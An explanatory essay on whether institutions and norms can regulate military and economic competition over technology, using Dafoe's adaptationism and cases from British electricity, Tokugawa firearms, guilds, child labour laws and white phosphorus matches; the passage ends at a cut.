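# Can global institutions and norms regulate military and economic competition to steer technology?

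## How military and economic competition shapes technology

Military-economic competition is rivalry between states, firms or other groups in which the losers give up resources, independence or their way of life. Scholars disagree about how much this rivalry, rather than deliberate choice, determines which technologies a society ends up with. If rivalry decides, a country that rejects a useful weapon or machine on moral grounds only delays its adoption or gives a neighbour the advantage. People would have some control over technology if they could change the terms of the rivalry through law, treaty or custom.

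In *On Technological Determinism* (*Science, Technology, & Human Values*, 2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended some forms of technological determinism, a family of claims that technology follows its own course and reshapes society. He also proposed a mechanism behind them. He closed by asking how societies have regulated economic competition to reach goals they chose, and whether global institutions and norms could regulate military-economic competition in the same way. An institution is a standing set of rules, usually with a body that applies them, such as a treaty with an inspectorate. A norm is a shared expectation about what may be done, whether or not it is written into law.

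### Military-economic adaptationism

Dafoe named his mechanism "military-economic adaptationism". It has three conditions:

- Groups compete intensely, and go on competing for a long time.
- Technology makes new arrangements possible: new machines, together with new ways of organising people around them.
- Some of these arrangements give the groups that adopt them a military or economic advantage over the rest.

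Where all three conditions hold, advantageous arrangements spread, because a group that adopts one grows richer or stronger and its neighbours then copy it or lose resources to it. This can happen even if everybody dislikes the outcome. Selection pressure is whatever makes some technologies and ways of organising spread while others die out. Dafoe claims that military and economic selection pressure has been strong enough, over long stretches of history, to push very different societies in similar directions. A group can therefore choose more or less freely when one of the conditions fails, such as when it is far from its rivals or when a technology gives no advantage.

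Earlier determinists lacked such a mechanism. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine" and Jacques Ellul of "la technique" as though these drove events, and critics could fairly reply that nobody had ever seen the Machine make a decision. In Dafoe's version, only people make decisions, but they cannot control what happens to them when a rival decides differently. He put this more sharply in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. To the old saying that technology merely opens a door, he answered that competition "forces us through".

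Dafoe pictures the pressures on technology as layers. Two people who want to build an odd machine need only agree with each other. To spread it widely, they need money and must avoid provoking too many other groups, so they face economic competition. The next layer is the possibility of war, which over most of history came eventually, even after centuries of peace. In his doctoral thesis, Dafoe put the natural environment at the top, because a society can outcompete all its neighbours and still be unable to sustain itself in its surroundings.

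An obvious difficulty is that wars are rare within a working lifetime, and few governments fall because they bought the wrong machines. Dafoe's answer is "vicarious selection", in which groups adapt to a threat before it strikes. He takes the term from the history of aviation, where designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of flying each one to see whether it crashes. Similarly, a general staff works out how it would fare against a better-equipped enemy and buys accordingly, and a company studies a competitor's factory.

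This extends the theory to peacetime but makes it less secure, because a general staff has little to go on except its own estimate, whereas a designer with a wind tunnel can test against real air. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative, and that military historians can make the same assumption without noticing. If leaders overrate a weapon, rivals may copy one another into buying something that helps none of them. An outside observer would see the weapon spread and could easily conclude that it worked. Dafoe concedes in the interview that when people have thoroughly absorbed a threat, a critic can equally well say that an ideology of capitalism or of military greatness drives their behaviour.

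### Britain's local electricity systems

Dafoe's main historical case is Japan's long retreat from firearms, but he also uses a smaller example from the historian of technology Thomas Hughes. Britain began public electricity supply around 1880 with small local systems. Hughes explains in *Managing Change* that the parishes, counties and vestries (parish bodies that also ran local services) saw large systems as a threat because they crossed boundaries, so no single local authority could regulate them or easily take them into public ownership. Many authorities had also invested in their own gasworks or small power stations. When the engineer Charles Merz tried in 1904 and 1905 to obtain powers for a coherent London system, local interests were strong enough in Parliament to stop him.

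In 1918, London had 50 separate electricity systems running at ten frequencies and 24 voltages, according to Works in Progress' *How the world's first electric grid was built*. A motor made for one district could overheat in the next. Parliament had helped cause this fragmentation through a series of Electricity Acts between 1882 and 1909, which confined private companies to small areas and let local authorities buy a company's plant at book value after 42 years. Investors therefore had little reason to build anything big.

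During the First World War, munitions factories needed far more power, coal prices more than doubled, and electricity demand rose more in four years than it had in the previous 32. Factories gave up their private generators and asked for a public supply, but the public supply could not keep up because generators were also scarce. Municipal systems began to connect to one another so that each could help meet the others' peak demand.

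In 1917 Merz, now head of a government subcommittee on electricity supply, extended the argument from wartime to the peace that would follow. Hughes lays out Merz's reasoning as a syllogism: the leading industrial powers use the most advanced energy technology; that technology is regional supply; so England must adopt regional supply if it wants to lead. Merz supported this with figures on power per worker in the United States and on new electrical industries in Norway, Sweden and Germany. This is a good example of vicarious selection, because the lack of a grid had not yet allowed foreign competitors to ruin British industry.

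Members of Parliament balked at compulsion all the same. The act they passed in 1919 set up Electricity Commissioners who, as the Science Museum Group's *Electricity Commissioners* notes, had no compulsory powers. The commissioners tried persuasion and mostly failed. In the mid-1920s a committee under Lord Weir reviewed the problem. Of 438 generating stations, it found no more than about 50 of a suitable size and efficiency. Its report also printed a table in which Britain used less electricity per head than Canada, Switzerland, Tasmania and Shanghai, among others. Parliament passed a stronger act in 1926, and the national grid began operating in 1933. (In the interview Dafoe misdates the change to the Second World War; his article ties it to the First.)

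The example partly supports the theory. A local arrangement that, on Dafoe's reading of Hughes, suited British ideas of democracy gave way when its costs became too high, and advocates of change pointed to foreign rivals. But the pressure worked slowly. Britain won the war with its patchwork of local systems, refused to abolish it in 1919, and took another fourteen years to get a working grid. Hughes also lists domestic reasons for the new committee, including unemployment and calls from some Labour members for public ownership.

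The United States, Germany and Britain all moved towards larger, connected electricity systems, but competition did not dictate who should own them. Works in Progress reports that eight holding companies controlled three-quarters of private electricity generation in the United States by 1932, while Germany connected its regions through a mixture of public and private owners. Britain left the power stations with their existing owners and put a public board in charge of running them.

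### The objection that people decide

Social constructivists, the historians and sociologists who came to dominate the study of technology after Mumford and Ellul, would explain the British case differently. They study closely how particular machines were developed, and they find people with competing ideas, dead ends, and outcomes that nobody could have predicted. Early bicycle builders, for example, did not know what form the bicycle would eventually take. Constructivists would put Merz at the centre of the British story. He was a consulting engineer whose father had helped to found a large power company, and he had wanted regional systems for over a decade. Lloyd George had told him that electricity supply was a matter of politics, not engineering, and Merz hoped to persuade Parliament by arguing that national survival was at stake.

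Hughes's work gives the constructivists some support. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) reads his larger history of electric power as describing a path-dependent and contingent process, in which early accidents shaped what came later. Some writers on war hold a similar view. FPRI's *War and Technology* (2009) quotes the historian Melvin Kranzberg's remark that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral, and adds that its effects depend on what people choose to do with it.

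The objection to technological determinism is also moral, because officials and companies can escape responsibility for bringing in a technology if they may say it is coming whatever anyone does. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, treats belief in determinism as one of the barriers to citizens having a say over new technology. Partly for this reason, few scholars accept the label of determinist. Dafoe recalls his doctoral department at Cornell telling him that nobody seriously held the position.

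Dafoe replies that scholars' conclusions tend to depend on the scale they study. Those who study meetings, letters and workshops tend to conclude that individuals and ideas decide what happens, while those who study centuries and continents tend to find regular patterns that no individual intended. Dafoe thinks both can be right at their own scale, and he compares them to scientists studying water. One group explains waves by wind, another explains them by stones thrown into a pond, and a third notices that the sea is highest when the moon is overhead, without knowing why. The first two groups would be wrong to dismiss the third's observation merely because nobody can see how the moon moves the water.

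A theory of military and economic competition might predict that countries would join their power stations with high-voltage lines, since one industrial country after another did so, but it could not predict what Britain's pylons would look like. The Central Electricity Board held a contest for their design, and the architect who judged it chose one with an Egyptian flavour.

I think the reply settles less than it appears to for anyone who wants to regulate competition.

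A few people negotiate a treaty, but if it holds, it can affect whole continents. Dafoe says in the same interview that much depends on the ideas and character of key individuals at pivotal moments. He also grants that military competition has declined a great deal in modern times, but adds that a warning about falling behind an adversary still influences domestic politics almost everywhere.

### Where competition is open to control

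The rules of competition are the laws, norms and physical facts that decide what counts as winning. Dafoe argues that people can control competition most where they make these rules, and least where the rules are physical facts. In the British electricity industry, Parliament wrote the 42-year purchase rule and could repeal it. But it could not change the fact that power lines lose less energy at higher voltages, which makes it cheaper to send power from a large, efficient station than to build many small ones. Parliament also could not rewrite the rules for American or German companies, and Dafoe asks whether global institutions could regulate competition between countries.

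He warns that theories of this type, including his own, can explain any outcome after the fact. If a technology did not spread, they can say that its advantage was too small or the competition too mild. The history of the British grid is an example. Coleman (2018), in *Security of Supply*, disputes the usual account that Britain built the grid to make electricity cheaper, and argues that governments of every party cared more about keeping the power on in the face of enemy attack, strikes, sabotage and accidents. Military-economic adaptationism fits both accounts, since cheap power is an economic advantage and secure power a military one, so neither account gives it much support. The theory also fits strikes and accidents rather badly, because these are not the work of a rival group.

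One of three ways to regulate competition is to reduce its intensity, so that losing does less harm. British towns did not fear conquest by their neighbours, which is surely part of why they could run small, inefficient power stations for forty years. Security guarantees and political union reduce the intensity of competition between states. This approach eases the pressure behind every technology at once, but it is hard to achieve.

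Institutions can also use taxes, liability laws, product standards and conditions on market access to change which products and methods are profitable, while leaving firms free to compete. Britain did this with its power stations after 1926. The Central Electricity Board bought a station's whole output and sold back what the owner needed for local customers, so owners no longer gained by keeping their stations unconnected to the others.

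Global institutions and norms can also forbid a particular weapon or manufacturing process without otherwise changing the rivalry. A ban is the simplest of these measures to write down, but rivals may shift their race to a technology the agreement doesn't limit, which is called displacement. A ban also needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying.

### When holding back pays

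A simple calculation shows how much restraint depends on verification and on the size of the prize. In each period, two rivals each choose whether to race or hold back, and no court can enforce an agreement between them. A side earns T in any period when it races alone, R if both hold back, and P if both race, where T > R > P. Each side values a payoff in the next period at d times the same payoff now, with d between 0 and 1. If one side breaks the agreement to hold back, the other finds out after L periods, and both race from then on.

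A side that keeps the agreement earns R in every period, worth R/(1 − d) in total. A side that breaks it earns T for L periods and P ever after, worth [T(1 − d^L) + P·d^L]/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Take R = 3 and P = 1. The smallest d at which restraint pays is then:

| Earnings from racing alone (T) | Breach found after 1 period | Breach found after 5 periods |
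| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.996 |

With a modest prize and quick detection, even a fairly short-sighted government does better by holding back. If detection takes four periods (T = 4), the weight a government must place on the next period for holding back to be worthwhile rises from 0.33 to 0.80. With a prize of 100, the agreement is fragile even if inspectors find a breach after one period, because a government that discounts the next period by more than about 2 per cent would rather cheat. Better inspection therefore helps most when the prize is moderate, and when the prize is very large, negotiators have to find a way to shrink it.

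Raising P from 1 to 2, with T = 4 and detection after one period, also increases the required d from 0.33 to 0.50, because a race that hurts both sides less is a weaker deterrent against starting one. Measures that make competition milder therefore help an agreement only if they cut the gain from racing alone by enough to compensate.

Of the model's many omissions, the most serious is probably that the side that cheats may keep its lead. The calculation returns both sides to an equal footing once the breach is discovered, but the purpose of breakout (leaving or breaking an agreement quickly enough to gain a lead before others can respond) is to make the footing unequal. If the side that cheated still earns 3 or more after discovery, no value of d makes restraint the better choice.

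The formula also leaves out the payoff to a side that holds back while its rival races, since it covers only whether cheating is profitable. This payoff may matter most to a state that fears conquest, and it could lead that state to break an agreement first out of suspicion alone. The model assumes only two players, each acting as a single decision-maker, who never mistake an innocent act for a breach and whose payoffs stay fixed while technology changes. It does not explain how restraint begins. Two sides that are already racing may both see that they would be better off stopping, yet neither can safely stop first. Political scientists have fuller theories of why arms control succeeds, but the prize, the delay and the weight on the future come up in some form in most real negotiations.

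### Questions for the historical cases

Dafoe's warning about after-the-fact explanations suggests what to ask about any case where a society or a group of rivals held back a technology.

Giving up a weapon is evidence of restraint only if the weapon offered a real advantage, and evidence of that advantage has to come from something other than the weapon's later spread. For the electricity grid, the physics of transmission and the Weir committee's count of inefficient power stations provide such evidence.

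A ban may postpone a technology or move its development somewhere less visible without changing its direction. British localism delayed large electrical systems and influenced who owned them, but it did not lead to a different kind of electricity supply.

Restraint is stronger evidence the longer it lasted and the more pressure it was under. Forty years of building only small power stations in a rich country that had no close rival for much of that time is weaker evidence than ten years of restraint between enemies who could each have gained by cheating.

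Restraint can end through a breach, a war, a new invention or the arrival of an outsider who never agreed to it, and a better-written treaty could address only some of these failures. In Britain, it ended through a wartime shortage, followed by years of argument about what foreign competitors might do next.

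## Tokugawa Japan and firearms

Dafoe's main test of his theory is Japan under the Tokugawa, a dynasty of shoguns, or military rulers, who governed from 1603 until 1868. Japanese armies relied heavily on guns in the decades before the Tokugawa took power, and some writers think their weapons were better than Europe's. Under the Tokugawa, the great lords largely stopped competing to improve their weapons. They began again in earnest only in the 1850s, after an American squadron sailed into the bay near the capital.

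### From two matchlocks to armies of gunners

In the traditional account, Portuguese traders sheltering from a storm in 1543 showed their guns to the lord of Tanegashima, a small southern island. The guns were matchlocks, which fire when a trigger lowers a smouldering cord onto the powder. The lord bought two and ordered a swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a short history from Japan's ministry of transport and tourism (MLIT). *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) notes that some historians think pirates and traders had already brought in guns made in Southeast Asia. Either way, smiths copied the guns quickly, and by 1545 they were making matchlocks at three centres in central Japan.

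Regional lords, called daimyo, had by then been fighting one another for over seventy years. At first guns were rare enough to serve as diplomatic gifts, and in 1552 the shogun sent one to a powerful lord whose loyalty he wanted. Soon lords were ordering them by the hundred. For the invasion of Korea in 1592, the Date family of Sendai gathered 100 gunners, 100 spearmen and 50 archers. For the Sekigahara campaign of 1600, which brought Tokugawa Ieyasu to power, the family had 1,200 gunners among roughly 2,700 men.

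Ieyasu completed a unification that two earlier warlords, Oda Nobunaga and Toyotomi Hideyoshi, had begun. Nobunaga's gunners won a famous victory at Nagashino in 1575, although Galindo García thinks later writers exaggerated their tactics. In 1588 Hideyoshi ordered peasants to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns. His officials mostly collected blades. One list from Kaga province records 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, draws on Japanese historians to argue that Hideyoshi mainly wanted to distinguish warriors from cultivators by restricting who could wear swords. Villagers could still keep guns to shoot boar and deer.

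### One victor and a quiet sea

After Ieyasu destroyed Hideyoshi's heir at Osaka in 1615, nobody in Japan could challenge him. But he had left the other lords in place, and some of those he had defeated in 1600, including the Mōri of Chōshū and the Shimazu of Satsuma, still held large territories. The shogunate had to stop them from rearming.

The Tokugawa government regulated gunsmiths first. In 1607 it made Nagahama, the district around the gun-making village of Kunitomo, the only authorised centre for guns and powder. Smiths there could not travel to other provinces, share their methods or sell a gun without first telling the government in Edo, now Tokyo. They received a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they had less reason to sell privately.

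From 1635 the lords also had to spend every other year in Edo, with an expensive retinue, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. Guards on the roads searched for guns entering the capital and hostages leaving it. Inspectors under modern arms treaties do similar work, but they don't hold hostages.

Some lords broke the rules. The Sendai domain secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn gunmaking, then set up a hidden gun works that produced weapons until the nineteenth century, according to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*. This did not restart the arms race, probably because one domain with extra matchlocks still had no hope of beating the shogun and his allies.

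Lords could also have bought weapons from foreigners, but over a generation the shogunate cut off most foreign contact. The English East India Company left in 1623 because its trade was unprofitable. The shogunate expelled the Spanish in 1624, and in 1635 it forbade Japanese to travel abroad. After a largely Christian revolt at Shimabara in 1637 and 1638, it expelled the Portuguese. From 1641 it confined the Dutch to Dejima, an artificial island at Nagasaki. Trade with Chinese, Koreans, Ryukyuans and the Ainu continued under supervision.

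For a long time no foreign power seriously tried to break these rules. *The Rise and Fall of the Suetsugu Maritime Dynasty of Tokugawa Japan* (Romans, 2022) describes how Japan and China's Qing empire had subordinated the Dutch by the end of the seventeenth century, and how East Asia was no longer a haven for pirates and warlords. Rob Wiblin, Dafoe's interviewer at 80,000 Hours, suggests that a Japan on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom to fall behind. But geography alone can't explain that freedom, since Britain was also an island and fought in most of Europe's great wars. Japan was also lucky that the Qing, its strongest neighbours, never tried to conquer it.

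### Perry and the return of competition

Some Japanese saw the danger well before it arrived. The scholar Aizawa Seishisai argued in 1825 that the country could resist foreigners only with foreign weapons. In 1842, the year Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, Sakuma Shōzan, an expert on Western gunnery, judged Edo's coastal defences to be poor. These warnings were an example of vicarious selection, adaptation to a threat before it strikes, but they led to little rearmament. The shogunate was short of money and could not defend the whole coast without letting the lords arm themselves, which it had spent two centuries preventing.

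Commodore Matthew Perry reached Edo Bay in July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers that could move against the wind. He demanded that Japan open itself to American ships and promised to return for the answer with a larger force. In 1854 the shogunate agreed to open two ports, and in 1858 it signed commercial treaties with the United States and four European powers. Foreigners accused of crimes in Japan were now tried by their own consuls, and Japan could no longer set its own tariffs. The Japanese called the treaties unequal because Japan gained no such rights in return.

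The shogunate now had to let the domains rearm, and some turned against it, as its founders had feared. Satsuma and Chōshū, both on the losing side in 1600, led the forces that overthrew it in 1868 in the name of the young Meiji emperor. According to Howell (2023) in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, new weapons and army reforms helped to speed the shogunate's collapse.

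The Meiji government abolished the domains in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873, which ended the samurai's claim to be the country's soldiers. It hired foreign engineers, sent officials abroad to study, and built railways, shipyards and arsenals. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and by 1911 it had negotiated away the last unequal treaty terms. In Dafoe's view, Japan's earlier choice could last only as long as Western powers did not force it to change.

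### Whether Japan gave up the gun

Much of the English-language writing on this episode goes back to *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for over two centuries after 1637 and went back to the sword. Kirkus Reviews called this reversal history's "one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Dafoe goes further in the 80,000 Hours interview and says that the technology "was forgotten" in Japan.

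Historians of Japan have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s, mainly because archival records show that guns remained common. Enomoto cites a 1687 record from the Matsumoto domain, where peasants held more than 1,000 guns and warriors only 200. In 1745 the 955 households of the Shiiba mountain villages owned 436 hunting guns, and by 1836 they owned 586. Galindo García reports an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation in Japan during the period. Most were old but working weapons from the civil wars.

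Perrin also gave weight to the samurai's distaste for a weapon that let a peasant kill a swordsman. The evidence for this is thin. *Displaying Authority* (Lauro, 2012) finds that guns were carried in the shoguns' wedding and funeral processions, where a ruling class ashamed of them is unlikely to have displayed them. It also finds marksmanship among the recognised martial arts. Between 1608 and 1621 alone, eight schools of gunnery produced 72 scrolls.

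Gunsmiths also kept their skills, making matchlocks in Kunitomo for four centuries and in Sakai for about three. Sakai's output peaked in the mid-seventeenth century, long after the wars had ended, with 3,883 guns in 1653. Galindo García links this peak to licensed demand from hunters and from farmers protecting their crops. By about 1700, Sakai's output had fallen to roughly 500 guns on one count he gives and fewer than 50 on another.

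That collapse is one part of Perrin's case that still holds. Lauro rejects the "reversion to the sword" but accepts that both production and military technology declined. The Japanese knew of flintlocks, which strike a spark and need no burning cord, from 1643. A Dutch captain presented one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks remained gifts and curiosities. Kunitomo's smiths made barrels lighter and added screws to their locks, but these were small refinements to the matchlock, which European armies had abandoned by the early eighteenth century.

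*Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post by lupusyonderboy, quotes a more practical explanation for the decline: once the lords could not get guns, the shogunate had no need to produce any itself. "No need" is too strong, since the shogunate still wanted guns for its own arsenals, as MLIT's *Guns as Status Symbols* explains. But the reasoning fits the fall in output better than samurai honour does, because a government that has disarmed its rivals can put off replacing its own weapons.

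Most of Dafoe's argument holds even if Japan never forgot how to make guns, because his theory requires only a long period without an arms race. But Japan would then be weaker evidence that a society can reject a useful weapon out of moral dislike.

Enomoto's evidence includes one real case of restraint between people who had guns and reasons to use them. Villagers rose against their lords fairly often, usually over taxes, and sometimes brought guns, but they fired them as signals. The lords mostly did not shoot at protesters. Enomoto describes an informal agreement, which lords kept largely because they feared losing their legitimacy among the people they governed. The Shimabara revolt was the great exception. An estimated 14,000 peasants, many of them practised hunters, held out against a far larger force with cannon, so the restraint elsewhere was not due to guns being ineffective. After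 the revolt, the lord of nearby Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from surviving rebels, and in 1639 his successor gave them back.

The shogunate enforced this norm severely. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water, and the shogunate also punished lords who fired on unarmed protesters. Villages oversaw the guns day to day. One village refused to renew a man's permission to have a gun because his neighbours thought him selfish, and gave the gun to someone they trusted. Control weakened in the nineteenth century, when more people lost their land and some joined armed gangs.

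### Why Europe kept racing

No European ruler did what Ieyasu had done. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman models the continent's wars as a tournament in which two rulers compete for a prize worth P, such as territory or glory. A ruler who decides to fight pays a fixed cost b to set up an army and the taxes to support it. He then chooses how much military effort to make, at a cost of c per unit, and his chance of winning equals his share of the total effort. The cost c is low for a ruler who can tax and conscript without much resistance.

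If c₁ is the stronger ruler's cost and c₂ the weaker's, the weaker ruler will fight only when

P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)².

The two sides' total effort is then P/(c₁ + c₂). Hoffman assumes that rulers learn by fighting, so weapons improve faster when effort is greater.

If b is 1, two equally matched rulers will fight over any prize worth 4 or more. If one can mobilise at a third of the other's cost, the weaker ruler will fight only for a prize worth at least 16. After 1615 every Japanese lord was in the weaker position, and alternate attendance and the controls on gunsmiths raised his costs further. Europe's leading rulers were more evenly matched, so they kept fighting and spending. Hoffman adds that they spent heavily on gunpowder weapons especially, and could easily copy one another's improvements.

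These numbers are illustrative, and the model treats a lord's costs as given, although the shogunate was deliberately raising them. The model still explains how one side's victory can end an arms race without anyone agreeing to stop.

Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, makes a related point about inventors and thinkers in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). Since nobody governed all of Europe, someone silenced by one ruler could move to another's territory, and rulers competed for talent. Some gunsmiths left Nagahama for Sakai to look for better work, but they were still under the shogun there.

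### The limits of isolation

The shogunate could restrain its lords without the consent of foreign governments, but it had no promises from them in return. European and American gunmakers moved from flintlocks to percussion locks and rifled barrels, and with each improvement Japan fell further behind what it would face when its isolation ended. The limit on firearms lasted two centuries, which is a very long time for any limit on weapons, but for most of that period it faced almost no challenge from outside.

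The shogunate also could not bargain for more time, because it had nothing to offer that Western governments wanted more than access to Japan. It could only avoid provoking them. In 1842, after news of China's defeat arrived through Nagasaki, the shogunate withdrew a standing order to fire on foreign ships, eleven years before Perry arrived.

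## Guilds, child labour and the white phosphorus match

The shogunate's limits on guns lasted because its authority covered the whole of Japan and outsiders stayed away. People who try to regulate economic competition rarely have that advantage. A town, a state or a country can restrict how its own producers work, but if buyers can get the same goods more cheaply elsewhere, those producers lose business and press for repeal.

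### Craft guilds and the countryside

For several centuries after about 1100, most craftsmen in European towns belonged to guilds, associations that held the sole legal right to practise a trade in an area. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) describes how they controlled who could enter the trade, how much each master produced, which techniques he used and what he charged. The clockmakers' guild in seventeenth-century Paris, a city of half a million people, allowed no more than 72 masters. Guilds also hindered the spread of new machines. When makers in the Netherlands and Basel adopted a ribbon frame with many shuttles, most European governments kept out the cheap ribbons it produced.

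People sometimes restrained a profitable technology, but the public rarely gained from it. On Ogilvie's evidence, the gains went to the masters, who could charge more, and to the rulers, who enforced the rules in return for money and political support. Masters made up at most 5 per cent of the inhabitants of Paris, Florence or Turin. Most guilds shut out women, Jews, migrants and anyone who could not afford the entrance fee, which for a journeyman grocer in sixteenth-century Paris was about nine years' wages. Officials probably did enforce guild privileges, since few people would have paid that much for them otherwise.

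Other historians defend guilds, arguing that they passed on skills, vouched for quality and let inventors profit by keeping imitators out. Ogilvie compares places where the same industry had strong guilds, weak guilds or none, and finds no sign that guilds made an industry more inventive. In the eighteenth century, England had the most advanced precision-instrument makers in Europe, partly because London's clockmakers' and spectacle-makers' companies no longer controlled who entered the trade or how they worked.

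A guild's rules held only inside its territory. After about 1500, much of the industry of England and the Low Countries moved to the countryside, where no single city could impose its rules because people from many other cities wanted to do business there. Hondschoote, a rural textile district in Flanders, outcompeted the Flemish urban guilds without any guild inspection of its cloth. In most of the rest of Europe, guilds persuaded governments to protect them from rural competitors, so competition from outside the rules now came from abroad. In 1758 the French industrial inspector Simon Clicquot-Blervache complained that guild standards made French goods too expensive to compete with foreign ones. France abolished its guilds in 1791.

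### Child labour and the fear of the next state

American states had a similar problem in the early twentieth century. Each could set a minimum age for work in its own factories, but goods crossed state lines freely. Ohio barred boys under 16 from its glassworks, while neighbouring West Virginia and Pennsylvania did not (Schuman 2017, *History of child labor in the United States*). Senator Albert Beveridge, who introduced a federal child labour bill in 1906, argued that businessmen in states with good laws would be at a disadvantage to those in states with bad laws.

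A year earlier, North Carolina's legislature had considered raising the minimum working age from 12 to 14 for girls and for children who could not read. Three-quarters of the state's spinners were under 14. The president of the Cotton Manufacturers' Association warned that every mill in the state would close, and the bill got no votes.

The mill owners may have been wrong about their own costs. One Connecticut manufacturer removed 400 children from his works and found that higher productivity and fewer accidents more than made up for the higher wages he had to pay. In a 1906 survey, 63 per cent of employers thought children were of no value to their industry. But a legislature that fears losing its mills may act before it has lost any, and so, as with vicarious selection in general, may adapt to a threat that does not exist.

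Congress finally passed the Keating–Owen Act in 1916, by 343 votes to 46 in the House and 52 to 12 in the Senate. The act barred a factory's goods from interstate and foreign commerce if, in the previous thirty days, the factory had employed children under 14, or had employed children of 14 and 15 at night, for more than eight hours a day or for more than six days a week. It did not forbid the employment itself. A father whose two sons worked at a cotton mill in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued to stop the act's enforcement.

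In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the government's lawyers explained why a rule needs to cover the whole market. They conceded that a state could perhaps turn away child-made goods at its own border, but this would not protect its manufacturers, who would still compete with those goods in other states and at the ports. The lawyers also doubted that child labour was cheaper, but said that manufacturers' belief in the saving was enough to delay or weaken state laws.

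The Court struck down the act by five votes to four. Justice Day, for the majority, held that manufacturing was not commerce, that the goods themselves were harmless, and that Congress had no general power to even out economic conditions between states. Justice Holmes, dissenting, replied that states could run their internal affairs as they liked but had no right to send their products across a state line on their own terms. He wrote that neighbouring states would have controlled that trade if there were no Constitution, but the Constitution gave the power to Congress.

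Congress then tried a 10 per cent tax on businesses that employed children, which the Court rejected in 1922. Congress proposed a constitutional amendment in 1924, but too few states ratified it. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 returned to the ban on interstate shipment and set a general minimum age of 16. In *United States v. Darby* (1941), the Court overruled its 1918 decision, as Annenberg Classroom's *Federal Power To Regulate Interstate Commerce Interpreted Narrowly* records. States can still adopt stricter rules, and the Economic Policy Institute notes that covered employers must follow the federal standard wherever the state's is weaker.

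### Laws, machines and rising incomes

Most of the decline in child labour had already happened by 1938. In 1880, 32.5 per cent of boys and 12.2 per cent of girls aged 10 to 15 were in the labour force, according to figures compiled by the economic historian Robert Whaples. By 1930, those shares had fallen to 6.4 and 2.9 per cent. Schuman adds that the 1938 act covered only about 6 per cent of the 850,000 children then at work, because it left out farms, bowling alleys, delivery jobs and other work.

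Whaples reports that most economic historians think legislation played a minor part in the decline of child labour. As incomes rose, more parents could afford to do without their children's wages. Schooling also expanded and brought higher returns, while new machines either did the work that children had done or required skills that few children had. So a state may have passed a minimum-age law largely because its employers no longer needed children.

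Carolyn Moehling tested this using census data on 13- and 14-year-olds from 1880, 1900 and 1910. If a minimum age of 14 reduced child labour, employment should have fallen more among 13-year-olds in the states that adopted it than among 14-year-olds there or 13-year-olds elsewhere. She found little effect. But Feigenbaum and Russo, in *The Effect of Child Labor Laws on Child Labor*, found large effects in complete census records from 1880 to 1930. The effects were strongest in the biggest cities, among children of immigrants, and in families where the parents worked in manufacturing or textiles. The laws had little effect on Black children.

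Feigenbaum and Russo have far more records, and their data run for another twenty years. The extra years may matter if enforcement improved, because early laws could then have had little effect and later ones a considerable one. In 1910 Maine had one factory inspector for the whole state, and around 1912 federal investigators found employers openly breaking the age limits in every state they visited.

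A uniform federal standard can't explain most of the decline in child labour, because none was in force for most of the period. Twenty-four states had minimum ages for factory work by 1900, and 17 more passed minimum-age laws in the next ten years. Fear of competition from neighbouring states stopped North Carolina from acting in 1905, but it didn't stop every state. A national rule probably mattered most for the states that held out.

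### Matches that poisoned their makers

White phosphorus matches were cheap and lit on almost any rough surface, but the phosphorus gave off fumes that caused phosphorus necrosis, or "phossy jaw", in the people who worked with it. The disease first attacked a decayed tooth, then spread to the other teeth and the jawbone, and could kill. *The Tortured History of the Match* (2009) excerpts a 1928 Diamond Match Company history that describes small, badly run factories where the workers' clothes and breath glowed in the dark. The matches were also dangerous at home, because one packet held enough phosphorus to kill a person.

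Doctors had reported 22 cases in Europe by 1845, according to *Phossy Jaw*, a timeline of the disease. By the second half of the century there was a safer match made with red phosphorus, which is not poisonous in the same way, but it needed a specially prepared surface to strike on. In 1891 the Salvation Army opened a factory in London that used only red phosphorus and paid its workers around twice the usual rate. The factory lasted about ten years. A single producer could offer a safer match, but it could not make customers buy it or stop competitors from selling the poisonous kind.

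In about 1898, French chemists found a way to make matches with phosphorus sesquisulphide, a compound of phosphorus and sulphur. These matches would strike anywhere and did not cause the disease. A ban on white phosphorus would no longer force customers to give up strike-anywhere matches, and makers could keep most of their business by changing the ingredients.

Finland had banned white phosphorus in 1872 and Denmark in 1874, a generation before the new match. France followed in 1897, Switzerland in 1898 and the Netherlands in 1901. Three of these five early bans came at about the time a good substitute appeared.

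A country that banned the manufacture of the poisonous match could also ban imports, but this protected its makers only in the home market. It could not protect their sales abroad, for the same reason that an American state could not protect its cotton mills. Governments of exporting countries therefore hesitated to ban the match. Japan was a particular difficulty because parents and children made many of its matches together at home, and European factories that paid more for safer materials would have to compete with these families.

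### The Bern Convention of 1906

On 26 September 1906, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland signed a convention in Bern that committed them to prohibit white phosphorus matches. At least four of the seven already had a ban. The convention required little change from those four, but it reduced the number of places where their match makers would have to compete with cheaper white phosphorus matches.

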